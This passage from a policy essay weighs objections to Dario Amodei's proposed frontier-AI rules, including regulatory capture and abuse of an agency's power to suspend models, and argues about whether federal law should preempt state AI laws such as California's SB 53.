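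Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays two other objections from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. The first is that officials would misuse the rules. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but has no plan for aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects that the largest companies, which have many lawyers, would write the rules and use them to keep others out.

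Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly addresses the second complaint. But a small company trying to reach the frontier would eventually have to comply, while Anthropic already does some version of most of what he proposes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing responsible. Scientific American reported similar suspicion of an earlier Anthropic call for a slowdown, which came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but legislators should get advice on the thresholds from people who don't work for the companies that must meet them.

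Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to dismiss after the Fable 5 suspension. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons, limiting how long each order lasts and having a court review it quickly would reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions, but would also slow the agency down. A law could let an agency stop a model immediately for a few days, then require the agency to justify any longer suspension to a judge.

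The last dispute is whether a federal law should preempt state rules, meaning that states could not set their own. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum in most areas, which states could exceed. He also opposes weakening tort liability, and would not let a company escape a claim just because it had followed the new law. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed a federal proposal to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*.

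Some AI safety advocates would accept federal preemption of state AI rules in exchange for federal rules on frontier safety. Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, from October 2025, describes a proposal by Dean Ball and Anton Leicht for such an exchange, with broad preemption. Shakeel Hashim, the newsletter's editor, called the proposal a terrible idea. He doubted it could pass the Senate and thought it would alienate safety advocates' allies on issues such as child protection. He preferred a narrow exchange, in which federal rules on frontier safety would replace only state rules on the same subjects.

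Trading SB 53's $1 million penalty for a federal power to block dangerous models would improve safety, provided that the federal government used the power. States would lose much more by giving up their laws on unfair competition, nuisance and negligence, because California is using the first two to seek court-ordered changes to OpenAI's testing. A preemption clause should therefore name the state duties it replaces and explicitly preserve the rest of state law.
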